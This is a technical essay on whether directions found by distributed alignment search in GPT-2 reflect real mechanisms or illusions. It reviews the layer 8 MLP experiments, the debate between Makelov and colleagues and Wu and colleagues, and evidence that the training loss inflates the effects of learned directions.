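Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in the activation space of that MLP's 3,072 neurons, at the last word of the sentence. They built their sentences from 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, and reserved half of each for testing. They trained on two templates, including "Then, [name] and [name] had lots of fun at the [place]", and tested on a third. GPT-2 small completes about 91% of the test sentences correctly, and the correct name's logit is on average 3.3 higher than the repeated name's.

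Every test patch came from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, so a patch that does nothing would score zero on both measures.

| Part of the layer 8 MLP that the patch copies | Fall in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| All 3,072 neurons | −8% | 0.0% |

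Based on the average logit difference, copying the activation along the learned direction cuts the odds in favour of the correct name from about 27:1 to about 6:1, while copying the whole MLP activation raises them to about 35:1. If the layer passed on the position signal, copying the whole activation should move the answer at least slightly towards the wrong name.

The interchange accuracy of 4.2% means that the patched model hardly ever preferred the wrong name. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, got about the same figure in their own run and interpret it as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues do not expect a single component outside the residual stream to flip the answer, though three components with effects of this size would together. They argue that a researcher who ran DAS in this layer and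 looked at the logit difference would wrongly add the MLP to the circuit.

The second and third rows of the table show the results of the *row-space test*, which splits the learned direction into its null-space and row-space parts, rescales each to length one, and patches along each separately. The null-space part must score zero because it cannot affect the layer's output. For the same reason, removing it should lower the score only a little if the learned direction works by carrying the position signal to the output. If the direction works by the mechanism above, the row-space part would be dormant and would need the null-space part to activate it. The score falls from 46.7% to 13.5% when patching along the row-space part alone, which points to the second explanation, though the row-space part is not perfectly dormant.

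The learned direction's composition also fits the theory. Its null-space part has a length of about 0.65 and its row-space part about 0.75, close to the 0.71 each would have if they were weighted equally. A random direction in this layer would have lengths of about 0.87 and 0.50, because the null space takes up three quarters of the dimensions.

These lengths allow a rough estimate of how much of the learned direction's effect comes from variation that W_out would normally remove. Let *a* be the gap between the two inputs along the null-space part and *b* the gap along the row-space part. Patching the learned direction pushes the activation along the row-space part by 0.75 × (0.65a + 0.75b), while patching the row-space part alone pushes it by *b*. If the fall in logit difference is proportional to the push, the ratio of 46.7 to 13.5 implies that *a* is about six times *b*. In that case,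 roughly five sixths of the effect comes from variation that W_out would normally remove. This is consistent with Makelov and colleagues' plots, where projections onto the null-space part separate the two name orders much more clearly than projections onto the row-space part.

They also measured what the MLP adds to the residual stream along one direction, the gradient of the name movers' preference for one name over the other. In normal runs, the MLP's output along this direction differs only weakly between the two name orders. After the patch, it differs strongly and with the opposite sign. This is more direct evidence than the logit difference because it shows that the MLP's output gives the name movers a signal that is absent in unpatched runs.

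### Could the layer matter after all?

The −8% for the whole MLP does not quite prove that the layer is uninvolved. The layer might contain two real position signals with opposite effects, which cancel when a patch copies both. One can combine any disconnected direction *d* and dormant direction *m* into (d + m)/√2 and (d − m)/√2. In the toy network, patching the first raises the output by 4 and patching the second lowers it by 4, just as two active signals that cancel would.

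A cancelling pair exists wherever there are both a disconnected and a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues doubt that strong signals that cancel almost perfectly are common in trained models. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also argues that cancelling subspaces are unlikely in practical models, because they would generally need two rows of a weight matrix to be multiples of each other. But that reason applies only to pairs of single neurons, and a search over mixtures of 3,072 neurons is much less constrained.

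A better reason comes from an experiment with a layer that could not have learned anything. Makelov and colleagues built an MLP with random weights and biases, scaled so that its outputs were as large as those of the real layer 8 MLP. They ran it alongside the real MLP on the same residual vectors, because replacing the real one might have made the model produce nonsense. They then used DAS to train a direction in the random MLP, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output.

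The resulting direction reduced the logit difference by more than the one in the trained MLP. A random layer has not learned to represent name order, let alone to store two versions that cancel. It only receives a residual vector that contains the position signal and has an output matrix that can write to the direction the name movers use. So a direction that works in layer 8 is much better evidence of where the layer is in the model than of what it computes. The trained MLP may also do something useful with name order, but the success of DAS there is not evidence that it does.

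If the effect depends on location, DAS should do worse in layers that are not between the communicating heads, and it did. Makelov and colleagues trained directions in every layer and found the largest effect in layer 8. The effect was also high in neighbouring layers, which is reasonable because some S-inhibition heads are in layer 7 and some name movers are in layer 10.

They had expected DAS to find working directions everywhere when given very little data, because it could fit accidental features of a few activations. With only two names and one template, the learned directions did score much higher on the training sentences than on new ones, but their effect in the other layers stayed small. Overfitting is a problem with small datasets, but it does not explain the result in layer 8, which held on new names and a new template.

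The model might instead represent name order across many dimensions of the MLP, which a single direction could not capture. To test this, Makelov and colleagues trained a 100-dimensional subspace in the same layer. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 62% and gave an interchange accuracy of 13%, somewhat better than the single direction. They then split each of its 100 basis vectors into a null-space part and a row-space part, and patched the 200-dimensional subspace spanned by these parts. This larger subspace contains the original one, but the reduction fell to 17% and the interchange accuracy to 2%.

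Copying more of the activation also has less effect in the toy network, when the patch copies both of the first two neurons. Once the null-space and row-space parts each receive their own values, the null-space part can no longer change the row-space part. An analogous 100-dimensional subspace in the residual stream kept its effect under the same procedure, so the procedure does not remove the effect of every subspace.

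Adding dimensions to the subspace does not prevent the illusion. If we start with one illusory direction and add others along which the activations barely differ between the two inputs, the added directions contribute almost nothing to the patch, so the larger subspace has nearly the same effect. This cannot continue indefinitely, because a subspace with all 3,072 dimensions is the whole MLP, and patching that has an effect of −8%.

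### The argument that such directions are common

The random-weight result suggests that the effect does not depend on anything specific to this MLP. Makelov and colleagues argue that it should occur in any MLP layer that lies between two communicating components but plays no part in their communication.

They assume that a yes-or-no concept affects the model's answer through a direction *r* in the residual stream. An earlier component writes the concept along *r* and a later one reads it. At every layer in between, the projection onto *r* separates inputs with the concept from those without it, and changing this projection has the same effect on the output as changing the concept in the text. An optimised direction in an MLP layer between the two components can then create an effect the model does not normally produce, as long as the layer has a dormant direction and a disconnected one.

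The dormant direction follows from linear algebra. If W_out has full rank, its outputs can point in any direction in the 768-dimensional space, so some activation *u* satisfies W_out u = r. Pushing the activation along *u* therefore makes the layer write along *r*, as the earlier component does. Makelov and colleagues checked the weight matrices in all twelve layers of GPT-2 small and found that they have full rank. They also found that the great majority of even the smallest singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix transmits particular directions, are well above zero. Because we assume the layer plays no part in the task, its activation should hardly vary along *u* when the concept changes.

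The disconnected direction requires the concept to be readable from the null space of W_out. The concept is readable from the residual stream by assumption. Multiplying by W_in should preserve it, because that matrix also has full rank and expands the vector to four times as many dimensions. The non-linear function applied next could in principle destroy the information.

The evidence that it does not comes from measurements on GPT-2 small:

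- For 250,000 random sets of four tokens in each layer, Makelov and colleagues compared distances and angles between activations before the non-linear function with those after it, in the null space only. The first set of values predicted the second well, with an r² of around 0.8 or more in every layer except the first.
- They tried to recover the residual stream's projection onto random directions from the MLP's activations. Linear regression explained 71% of the variation on average.
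- They added or subtracted a small multiple of a random direction in the residual stream and trained a classifier on the MLP's activations to tell which they had done. It was right 99.6% of the time when the change was a tenth of the vector's length, and still 83% of the time when it was a thousandth.

Makelov and colleagues also prove that if the geometry survived exactly, up to a change of scale, any two groups that a flat boundary separates before the non-linear function is applied would remain separable in the null space. An r² of 0.8 is close to this condition but does not meet it, so the proof supports the conclusion for a real layer but does not guarantee it. The regression and the classifier used the full activation, including the row space, so they show only that the layer retains the information somewhere.

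The argument also gives better evidence that such directions exist than that their effects are strong. Because a patched direction has length one, the mechanism can add at most (Δ/2) W_out *m* to the residual stream. If the inputs differ little in the null space, or if W_out transmits *m* weakly, the effect may be too small to mislead anyone. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller than that of changing the concept itself.

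Several of the assumptions could fail. The concept might not be a single direction, or the direction might change from layer to layer. The MLP might take part in the computation, in which case *u* would vary with the concept and not be dormant. The position signal in the indirect object task seems to meet the assumptions, since Makelov and colleagues found a residual stream direction for it that passed further checks.

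If the argument is right, there is reason to doubt a direction found in an MLP layer even when nobody has tested that layer. DAS could find an apparently meaningful direction in every MLP layer between two communicating components. But the circuits that researchers have traced tend to be sparse, with most MLP layers playing no significant role in a given task. If every direction were real, all the layers between the components would be involved, which Makelov and colleagues consider very surprising. The argument implies that some of the directions must be illusory, but it doesn't identify which.

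### Two demonstrations and a prediction

The demonstrations cover two tasks in two models of the same family. Makelov and colleagues found the pattern in the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and in factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where the effect of patching disappeared once they removed the null-space part of the direction. In the conference version of their paper, they say that they do not prove the pattern is prevalent and that their argument for its prevalence is informal.

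Wu and colleagues, who criticise other parts of the argument, agree that directions of this sort will be common in MLP layers, though they reject the word "illusion" for them. But the fact that such directions exist does not show how often researchers who use DAS report one as a finding. To measure how well detection methods work, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates cases with a known answer by adding pathways to a real model. These pathways have no effect on the model's benchmark prompts.

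Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, later studied more models and found that directions trained with the usual DAS loss have a larger effect than whole-state patching at most of the places they examined inside language models. The same is true of the layer 8 direction, at 46.7% against −8% for whole-state patching. However, this is a broader test than one for a dormant pathway. Patching part of an activation has a larger effect than patching all of it whenever the rest pushes the output back, and this can happen without a dormant pathway.

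## Are such directions illusions or real structure?

In their reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues call the supposed illusions "simply discoveries about distributed representations", meaning representations spread over many neurons. The reply's seven authors include all five who wrote the paper that introduced DAS.

Wu and colleagues argue that a layer's activations depend on the earlier layers, while its null space depends on the weights after it. There is no reason to expect the activations to be orthogonal to the null space, so activations that carry a real signal will usually vary in the null space too. A faithful direction may therefore have a large null-space component, and the row-space test could reject it because the test removes that component. They think the evidence for such directions in GPT-2 is weak, but they would treat a well-supported case as interesting evidence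 of "latent causal structure".

### The counterexample

Wu and colleagues use the toy network with hidden activation (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1). They test the third neuron, (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues think truly carries the input. The row space of the output weights is the line through (0, 2, 1), so the third neuron splits into a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8).

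Suppose we patch from x′ = 5 into x = 1. The activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the dot product of this difference with the row-space part is 0.8. The patch therefore adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16) to the activation, which raises the output by 2 × 0.32 + 0.16 = 0.8. Patching the third neuron itself raises the output by 4. The row-space part keeps only 20% of the effect, so the direction seems to fail the test even though both sides consider it faithful.

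But the patching formula requires a vector of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.447. The formula uses the vector twice, to measure the difference and to apply it, so the short length multiplies the effect by 0.447² = 0.2, which accounts for the entire loss. Makelov and colleagues patch the subspace spanned by the row-space part, which means using the unit vector (0, 0.894, 0.447). The measured difference is then 1.789, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output is 5.

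The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction gives:

| Direction | Output after patching it | Using its unscaled row-space part | Using that part at length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 (20% of the effect) | 5 (100%) |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 (40%) | 5 (100%) |

The arithmetic shows that rescaling both parts, as the original code does, makes the apparent illusion smaller. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote but think it makes the illusion larger. Their mistake probably comes from their formula for the gap between the two patches, which multiplies a term for the null-space part by a term for the row-space part. Rescaling both parts in the formula raises the gap from 0.8 times the change in *x* to 2 times. But the formula assumes that the two parts add up to the original direction, which they don't after rescaling.

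So the counterexample doesn't show that the test, as Makelov and colleagues ran it, rejects good directions. But the test doesn't reject the bad direction in this network either. The network outputs a single number, so its row space is one line, and every direction that affects the output has the same row-space part once that part is scaled to length one. Patching along that line copies everything the output depends on, so it has the same effect as patching the whole state.

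The layer 8 MLP has a 768-dimensional row space, so there the result does depend on the direction. Suppose two activations differ only along *v*, by an amount δ, and let *r* be the row-space part of *v*. They differ by δ|r| along the unit vector r/|r|, so patching along that vector adds δr. Since W_out r = W_out v, the layer's output changes exactly as if we had patched *v*. A direction can therefore lie largely in the null space and still pass. Patching only the row-space part loses the effect when the activations vary much more along the null-space part than the lengths of the two parts would suggest. In layer 8, the two parts have similar lengths, but the activations seem to vary several times more along the null-space part.

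GPT-2 also has a faithful direction that overlaps with a null space but keeps most of its effect when the null-space component is removed. Makelov and colleagues trained this direction in the residual stream after layer 8. They defined the row space as the directions that the three name mover heads read when deciding where to attend. The learned direction's component in that space had 91% of its length, and the perpendicular null-space component had about 41%. Removing the null-space component reduced the fall in logit difference only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Wu and colleagues are right about the geometry, but the overlap they describe is not enough to make a direction fail this test.

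### Is 4% a failure?

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They consider the interchange accuracy of about 4% in the layer 8 MLP a failure, partly because they had earlier found around 85% in Alpaca, a larger model, even on unfamiliar kinds of input. In their own run on GPT-2, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached 70%. Interchange accuracy would therefore not have misled a researcher who relied on it.

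They also argue that the logit difference can fall by a large fraction while behaviour barely changes. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. This is a fair warning about the measure, but the model in the example starts with almost equal probabilities for the two names. GPT-2 does not, and when only the two names are counted, the layer 8 patch makes the wrong one about four times as likely as before.

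Makelov and colleagues respond to the low accuracy by arguing that several heads share the position signal, so patching one component should rarely flip the answer. Wu and colleagues' own results in the reply support this. They trained a direction in each attention head of layer 8 separately and got an interchange accuracy of about 0% every time, even for heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had already identified as carrying the signal. The two heads together reached less than 20%, and the output of the layer's whole attention block reached 48%. Wu and colleagues sensibly infer that the signal is distributed across heads, but then 4% in the MLP can't by itself show that the signal is absent there. The better reason for excluding the MLP is that copying all of it does not move the answer towards the wrong name.

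High interchange accuracy does not reliably rule out an illusion either. In factual recall, the directions that Makelov and colleagues trained often changed the answer outright, although Wu and colleagues object that each was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* provides clearer evidence because it added hidden pathways to GPT-2 small that could be switched off. It trained DAS to change whether the model continued a sentence with "he" or "she". With the three kinds of pathway that push individual units outside their normal range, DAS succeeded in 87% to 91% of tests. In at least 90% of those successes, the added pathway supplied more than half of the model's preference for the new answer.

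Wu and colleagues also object to the plots in which null-space projections separate the two name orders better than row-space projections. They point out that such plots show only correlation, and that Huang and colleagues found neurons whose activations tracked a concept without affecting the output. This is true, but the main evidence against the layer 8 direction comes from patches, which are interventions and so test causal effects.

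### Two signals that cancel

Wu and colleagues offer another description of the toy network. If we rotate the first two axes by 45 degrees, the hidden activation becomes (x/√2, −x/√2, x) and the output weights become (√2, √2, 1). The output is then:

x − x + x = x

Patching the first coordinate gives x′ − x + x = x′, and patching the third gives x − x + x′ = x′. On this description, the network copies its input in two ways. One is the supposedly illusory direction, which the second coordinate normally cancels.

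A network with two neurons shows why the two descriptions are hard to separate. Both neurons hold *x*, and the output is the first minus the second, so it is 0 for every input. Patching the first neuron from x′ = 5 into x = 1 changes the output to 4. One description is that both neurons carry a real signal and the signals cancel. The other is that (1, 1)/√2 is disconnected, (1, −1)/√2 is dormant, and the first neuron is an equal mixture of the two. The row-space test would flag the first neuron as illusory, because its row-space part never varies. But both descriptions are true of this network, and no patch between two of its normal activations can give evidence for one over the other.

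Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that near-perfect cancellation is common, although they note that some heads in GPT-2 work against others. If effects add, the rest of the MLP in layer 8 would have to contribute about −55 percentage points to bring the direction's 46.7% down to the whole layer's −8%. The heads known to oppose others are weak evidence for cancellation this large, because they reduce the model's preference for the right name without removing it. But this argument is about plausibility, and nobody has measured how often signals cancel inside a layer.

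Makelov and colleagues' experiment with random weights is more informative. Anyone who interprets the layer 8 result as two cancelling signals should probably interpret the working direction in the random MLP the same way. That may be algebraically correct, but we could then learn very little from such signals about what a trained layer has learned. The experiment would be stronger if they had also reported the effect of copying the whole random layer, which would show whether its signals cancel in the same way.

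Testing other text could help to separate the two accounts, because the row-space part might vary there. If it did, the two supposed signals would no longer change together, and researchers could test whether the model uses either of them. Makelov and colleagues ran their residual stream direction on ordinary web text and found that it was active there too. The same experiment on the MLP direction would bear directly on this dispute.

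### Does the verdict depend on the axes?

The rotation that makes the supposedly illusory direction carry the input also changes the status of the third neuron. Makelov and colleagues use the axes (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3. On these axes, an input *x* has coordinates x/√2, −3x/√6 and 0, and the output weights are √2, 0 and √3. The second axis is therefore disconnected and the third is dormant.

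In these axes, the third neuron, the original "faithful" direction, is a mixture of the disconnected axis and the dormant one, with weights of about −0.82 and 0.58. Patching it works by the same mechanism that was supposed to make the other direction illusory. Nothing in the network's arithmetic makes one set of axes more correct than the other, and Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this example.

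They answer that such a rotation would have to cross the boundary between components in a real transformer. The first two neurons represent the MLP, and the third represents a signal that bypasses it through the residual stream.

If we rotate the axes only within the MLP, the null space of W_out stays the same, and so does the effect of copying all 3,072 neurons. The evidence against the layer 8 direction therefore depends on treating the MLP as a unit, but not on treating its individual neurons as special.

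Makelov and colleagues defend that choice with evidence that attention heads dominate in tasks that manipulate text in the prompt, while MLP layers help to recall facts and common word pairs. An explanation that mixes the two is probably more complicated. But this pattern is generalised from a few traced circuits, and a task could spread one computation over both. The architecture gives some independent support, since an MLP's neurons can affect the rest of the model only through W_out. However, neurons are also units of the architecture, and interpretability researchers have largely stopped treating each one as a unit of explanation.

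### An author on both sides

Atticus Geiger, the DAS paper's lead author, co-wrote both the reply and the version of Makelov and colleagues' paper published at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Geiger is not an author of the preprint that the reply addresses, but Makelov and colleagues thank Geiger there for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative" and for help writing parts of it.

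Both versions keep "illusion" in the title and report the same main results, but they frame them differently. The preprint discusses at length why the word is justified, including the arguments about cancellation and component boundaries, and the conference version omits this discussion. The conference abstract attributes the illusion to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions, a qualification that the preprint makes only in its introduction.

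In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues also describe the toy network's illusory direction in terms much closer to the reply's, writing that it "also fully mediates the information flow". They add in a caption that if we patch arbitrary subspaces, we must treat the rotated network as analytically identical to the original. Page limits could explain the missing discussion, but not these changes. The changes aren't a retraction, though, because Makelov and colleagues still argue that DAS can "fabricate" a variable.

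The conference version differs from the preprint in stating that the effect seems "strongest when overfitting to a small dataset". This fits the evidence poorly, because overfitting does not explain the layer 8 direction. The preprint treats overfitting as a separate problem.

### Harmless and pernicious departures

Christopher Potts, who also co-wrote the reply, later worked with Grant, Han and Tartaglini on *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, which examines when it matters that a patch puts a model into a state it would not normally reach.

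Grant and colleagues first show that interventions often push a model's activations into abnormal states. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius *r* around zero. Copying the first neuron's value from (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and outside the disc. Patching ordinary neurons can therefore produce abnormal states too, as Wu and colleagues had argued. In language models, Grant and colleagues found such states when they used DAS, when they used sparse autoencoders, and when they added the average difference between two groups of activations.

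A departure that lies in the null space of everything that follows doesn't change the output, so it is harmless to many claims. A departure is *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs but affects the output after an intervention. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units that outputs "A" when the units' sum is above zero. The third unit is off for every normal input. Adding the average difference between A and B inputs to one B input turns the third unit on and leaves the other two at zero. The output changes to "A" as expected, but the units that normally produce that answer contribute nothing to the change.

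They also describe a patch that looks correct in one context and fails in another. In an extended version of their network, the patched activation gives the expected answer, A, until a context value passes 0.75, and then gives C. Without the patch, the context value had to reach 1 before the network could answer C. Even a researcher who only wants to control a model therefore has to test a patch in many contexts.

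Whether a departure does harm depends on the claim the patch is meant to support, which explains much of the dispute over layer 8. The patch is good evidence that changing the activation along this direction can shift GPT-2's preference between the names, but poor evidence that GPT-2 normally uses the MLP to pass on name order. "Latent causal structure" is a reasonable name for what patching reveals, as long as nobody takes it to mean the route the model uses without the patch.

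*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* has the most direct evidence so far on how often successful patches depend on hidden pathways. In four unmodified models with up to 7 billion parameters, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on later neurons being outside their normal range. This low rate is reassuring, but the interventions were all in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions than inside MLP layers. The measure also missed nearly all planted pathways in which each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

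The same experiments give each side some support. When the researchers excluded the direction DAS had originally found and the one along which activations varied most, DAS still succeeded in 24% to 33% of tests on Pythia-6.9B. None of those 2,232 successes depended heavily on out-of-range neurons, which fits the view that real signals are spread over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, DAS succeeded 154 times under the same restriction on a task about matching verbs to subjects, and 49 of those successes did depend heavily on out-of-range neurons. These 49 are only candidates for illusions, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

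### Several explanations of one network

More data about hidden pathways would not fully settle the question, because one network can have several explanations that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues found different circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and different interpretations of the same circuit. Several algorithms could each reach 100% interchange accuracy on one network, and a single algorithm could do so in several subspaces.

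This supports Wu and colleagues' claim that a complex network is likely to have multiple correct high-level descriptions. But it weakens the case for using interchange accuracy to find the one place where a model represents something, because several places may get a perfect score.

Some of this freedom is unavoidable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simpler causal model whose output stays within a set error of the circuit's output. Under this definition, a circuit always counts as an interpretation of itself. That interpretation is useless, so a researcher has to choose a level of detail, and different choices give different interpretations.

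Additional interventions can still rule out some explanations. Wu and colleagues note that patching the second coordinate should have different effects under the two descriptions of the toy network. The result of copying the whole layer 8 MLP rules out the explanation that the layer simply passes on name order. Keeping that explanation requires assuming a second signal that cancels the first.

Whether to accept the longer explanation depends on its purpose. If the purpose is only to predict the results of interventions, x − x + x is as good as x. Makelov and colleagues have good reason to leave out the two terms that always cancel if the purpose is to describe how the model produces its answer in an ordinary run, because those terms add nothing to that description.

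## How much of a learned direction's effect comes from the training objective?

In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, patching one learned direction shifted the model's answer a good deal, while copying the whole MLP activation did not. This is odd because the whole activation contains the direction, but milder versions of the mismatch are common in published results. Tanyel and Ayvaz call the difference in effect the excess, and they ask whether it comes from the model or from the objective used to train the direction.

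Whole-state patching is a good reference because it involves no training, and researchers know its effect at the final state in advance. The final state is the residual vector at the last position after the last layer, and the model uses only this vector to score the next token. Copying it from input A into a run on input B therefore reproduces A's output exactly. The total effect is the resulting change in the log odds between the two answers, which is the same as if A's text had replaced B's. If a learned direction at the final state changes the log odds by more than this, changing the input from B to A would not produce the excess.

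### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ now stand for the whole difference between the two activations, act_A − act_B. Let *w* be the gradient of the log odds, which gives the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves in each direction. For small changes, moving the activation by a vector *u* changes the output by w·u. Whole-state patching moves it by Δ, so its effect is w·Δ. Patching a direction *d* moves it by (d·Δ)d, so the effect is:

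(w·d)(d·Δ)

If we patch every direction in a complete perpendicular set, the movements add up to Δ and the effects add up to w·Δ. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than all of them combined only if the others, taken together, move the output the opposite way. This holds to first order, ignoring any curvature in how the output depends on the activation.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The concept changes only the first coordinate, but the output depends equally on both. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching the direction (1, 0). Patching the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.92, 0.38), has a larger effect, because it moves the activation by about (0.85, 0.35) and so changes the output by 1.207. Patching the remaining perpendicular direction as well would move the activation by a further (0.15, −0.35) and change the output by −0.207,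 bringing the total back to 1.

The concept never changes the second coordinate, but the patch moves it by 0.35. The negative effect of the perpendicular direction is this movement in reverse. So a negative effect from the rest of an activation doesn't require a separate signal that opposes the concept.

If *w* = (0, 1), the output does not depend on the only coordinate that changes, so whole-state patching has no effect. Patching along the halfway direction (0.71, 0.71) moves the activation by (0.5, 0.5) and has an effect of 0.5. This is the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described, with (1, 0) as the disconnected direction and (0, 1) as the dormant one. In their mechanism, *w* and Δ are at right angles, but the excess over whole-state patching also appears at smaller angles.

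For an angle θ between *w* and Δ, the best direction lies halfway between them, and the ratio of its effect to the whole-state effect is:

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1 when the two vectors are parallel, 1.207 at 45 degrees and 1.5 at 60 degrees. In tasks that always contrast the same two answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the final state. The cosine of that angle is 0.179, so the best direction should move the output about 3.3 times as far as the whole state does. The angle is large because most of the difference between the two activations does not affect the choice between those two answers.

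A trained direction has to work for many pairs of inputs at once, so Tanyel and Ayvaz average wΔᵀ over the pairs and make the result symmetric to get a matrix *M*. The mean effect of a direction is dᵀMd. The largest eigenvalue of *M* is the largest mean effect any single direction can have, and the sum of the eigenvalues is the whole-state effect. In the example with w = (1, 1), the eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207. A researcher can compute all of these before training anything. The proof checker Lean has verified the proofs of the first-order results.

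Patching a single direction can also have less effect than patching the whole state. Suppose that *w* and Δ are both (1, 0) for one pair and both (0, 1) for another. Whole-state patching has an effect of 1 on each pair, but no single direction has an average effect above 0.5. Similarly, in the indirect object task with twenty names, the best single direction had less than the total effect in every model, and DAS reached only about a fifth of the total effect. When DAS could use 16 or more dimensions, it exceeded the total effect every time.

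### What the loss rewards

DAS normally uses a cross-entropy loss, which falls whenever the desired answer becomes more probable and reaches zero only at a probability of 1. Language models rarely assign an answer that probability, so the loss can keep falling after the patched output matches the model's output on the other input. Training therefore moves towards the direction with the largest effect. A squared error between the patch's effect and the total effect avoids this because it is smallest when the two are equal.

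Many older methods choose a direction without measuring the effect of a patch. One of them takes the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs. In the two-dimensional example, this gives (1, 0), and patching along it has an effect of exactly 1, the same as patching the whole state. Patching along the direction of *w* also has an effect of exactly 1. Only directions between these two have a larger effect, and a method would favour them only if its objective rewarded a larger effect.

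Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks covered grammar, the sentiment of reviews, facts about cities and other subjects, and indirect objects. For each task and model, they trained one direction at the final state with each of four objectives, starting from the same three random directions. The objectives were cross-entropy, a squared error aimed at each pair's total effect, the average effect, and a distribution-matching loss from another group.

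With cross-entropy, DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and the median effect was 2.3 times the total effect. With the squared error, which targets the total effect, DAS unsurprisingly ended close to it, a median of 3.0% away. The model, the data and the starting directions were the same for both losses, so nothing in the model forces DAS to the higher value. In thirteen of the models, the angle formula predicted the largest effect of any direction to within a median of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model.

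The exceptions support this explanation. DAS often failed to exceed the total effect in grammar tasks where the patch had to favour the desired answer over "ever", a word to which the models gave a median probability of only 0.003 to 0.006. Most of the possible gain in log odds came from making "ever" less likely. Cross-entropy barely rewards that, because lowering such a small probability leaves almost no extra probability for the desired answer.

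Tanyel and Ayvaz also considered several other explanations:

- The inputs might differ in a second way that pulls the output back and makes the whole-state effect too small. In some grammar pairs, for example, "senators" became "minister", which changes the word as well as its number. When they rebuilt these pairs so that only the number changed, DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases, by about as much as before.
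- DAS might be fitting accidents of its training examples. But in the indirect object task with two names, it exceeded the total effect on unseen templates in all 13 models tested. A direction that pushes every example too far will do the same to new examples, so testing on new data does not expose it.
- Training might have stopped too early. Ten passes through the data gave much the same results as one.

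The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction from the training sentences. In many of those cases, though, the search found no direction whose effect clearly exceeded the total effect, so there was little excess for DAS to show.

The problem seems to persist in larger models. From the smallest to the largest of three sizes, the effect of DAS relative to the total effect grew by a median of 16% in Pythia, 18% in Qwen2.5 and 29% in Llama. Some of these models differed in more than size, but the excess also grew from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-32B.

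### Inside the model

At earlier places in the model, nobody knows the whole-state effect in advance, because information also reaches the output through other positions, so Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it. They patched the residual stream at the end of each part of the sentence, in every second layer, for 78 tasks in six models of up to a billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that the change in input could reach. The median excess at those places was 14% of the total effect.

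Whole-state patching might understate a place's contribution if later layers combine that place's state with another position that still holds its old value. To account for this, they repeated the measurement with one other part of the sentence also patched, counting only what the original place added. They then used the larger of the two measurements on the training pairs as the reference. DAS still exceeded this stronger reference at 15,998 places.

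The table shows effects at four places in Qwen2.5-0.5B as multiples of the total effect. For the whole state, it gives the stronger reference. The first three places come from reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", where the answers are "great" and "terrible". The last comes from a sentence about a doctor that ends with "I felt very".

| Place | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction with attention held fixed |
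|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Final state | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The last column comes from a test of how the excess reaches the output. A patch at "cherished" can change both what later attention heads copy from that word and how much weight they give it. To separate the two, Tanyel and Ayvaz held every later attention weight at its value from the unpatched run. Holding the weights fixed removed nearly all of the learned direction's effect at "cherished", but none of it at the final state, because there is no attention after that point.

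The same geometry applies to attention scores. If *a* is the gradient of a head's pre-softmax score for a position, whole-state patching changes the score by a·Δ, and patching *d* changes it by (a·d)(d·Δ). A direction halfway between *a* and Δ can therefore raise the score even when a·Δ is zero and whole-state patching leaves the attention weight roughly unchanged.

Over all the places, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching. The small loss for whole-state patching means that the procedure does not simply break the model. In every model, attention carried well over half of DAS's median effect in grammar tasks about words such as "any" or about questions, but only about a fifth in subject-verb agreement tasks.

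At 4,300 places, DAS had a positive effect while whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even with help from another part of the sentence. The row for "very" shows one of the larger examples. The median DAS effect at these places was 4% of the total effect, and nine in ten were below 43%. These places look like the hidden pathways that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* warns about. Limiting the size of the patch would not exclude them, because patching one direction never moves an activation further than copying the whole state does.

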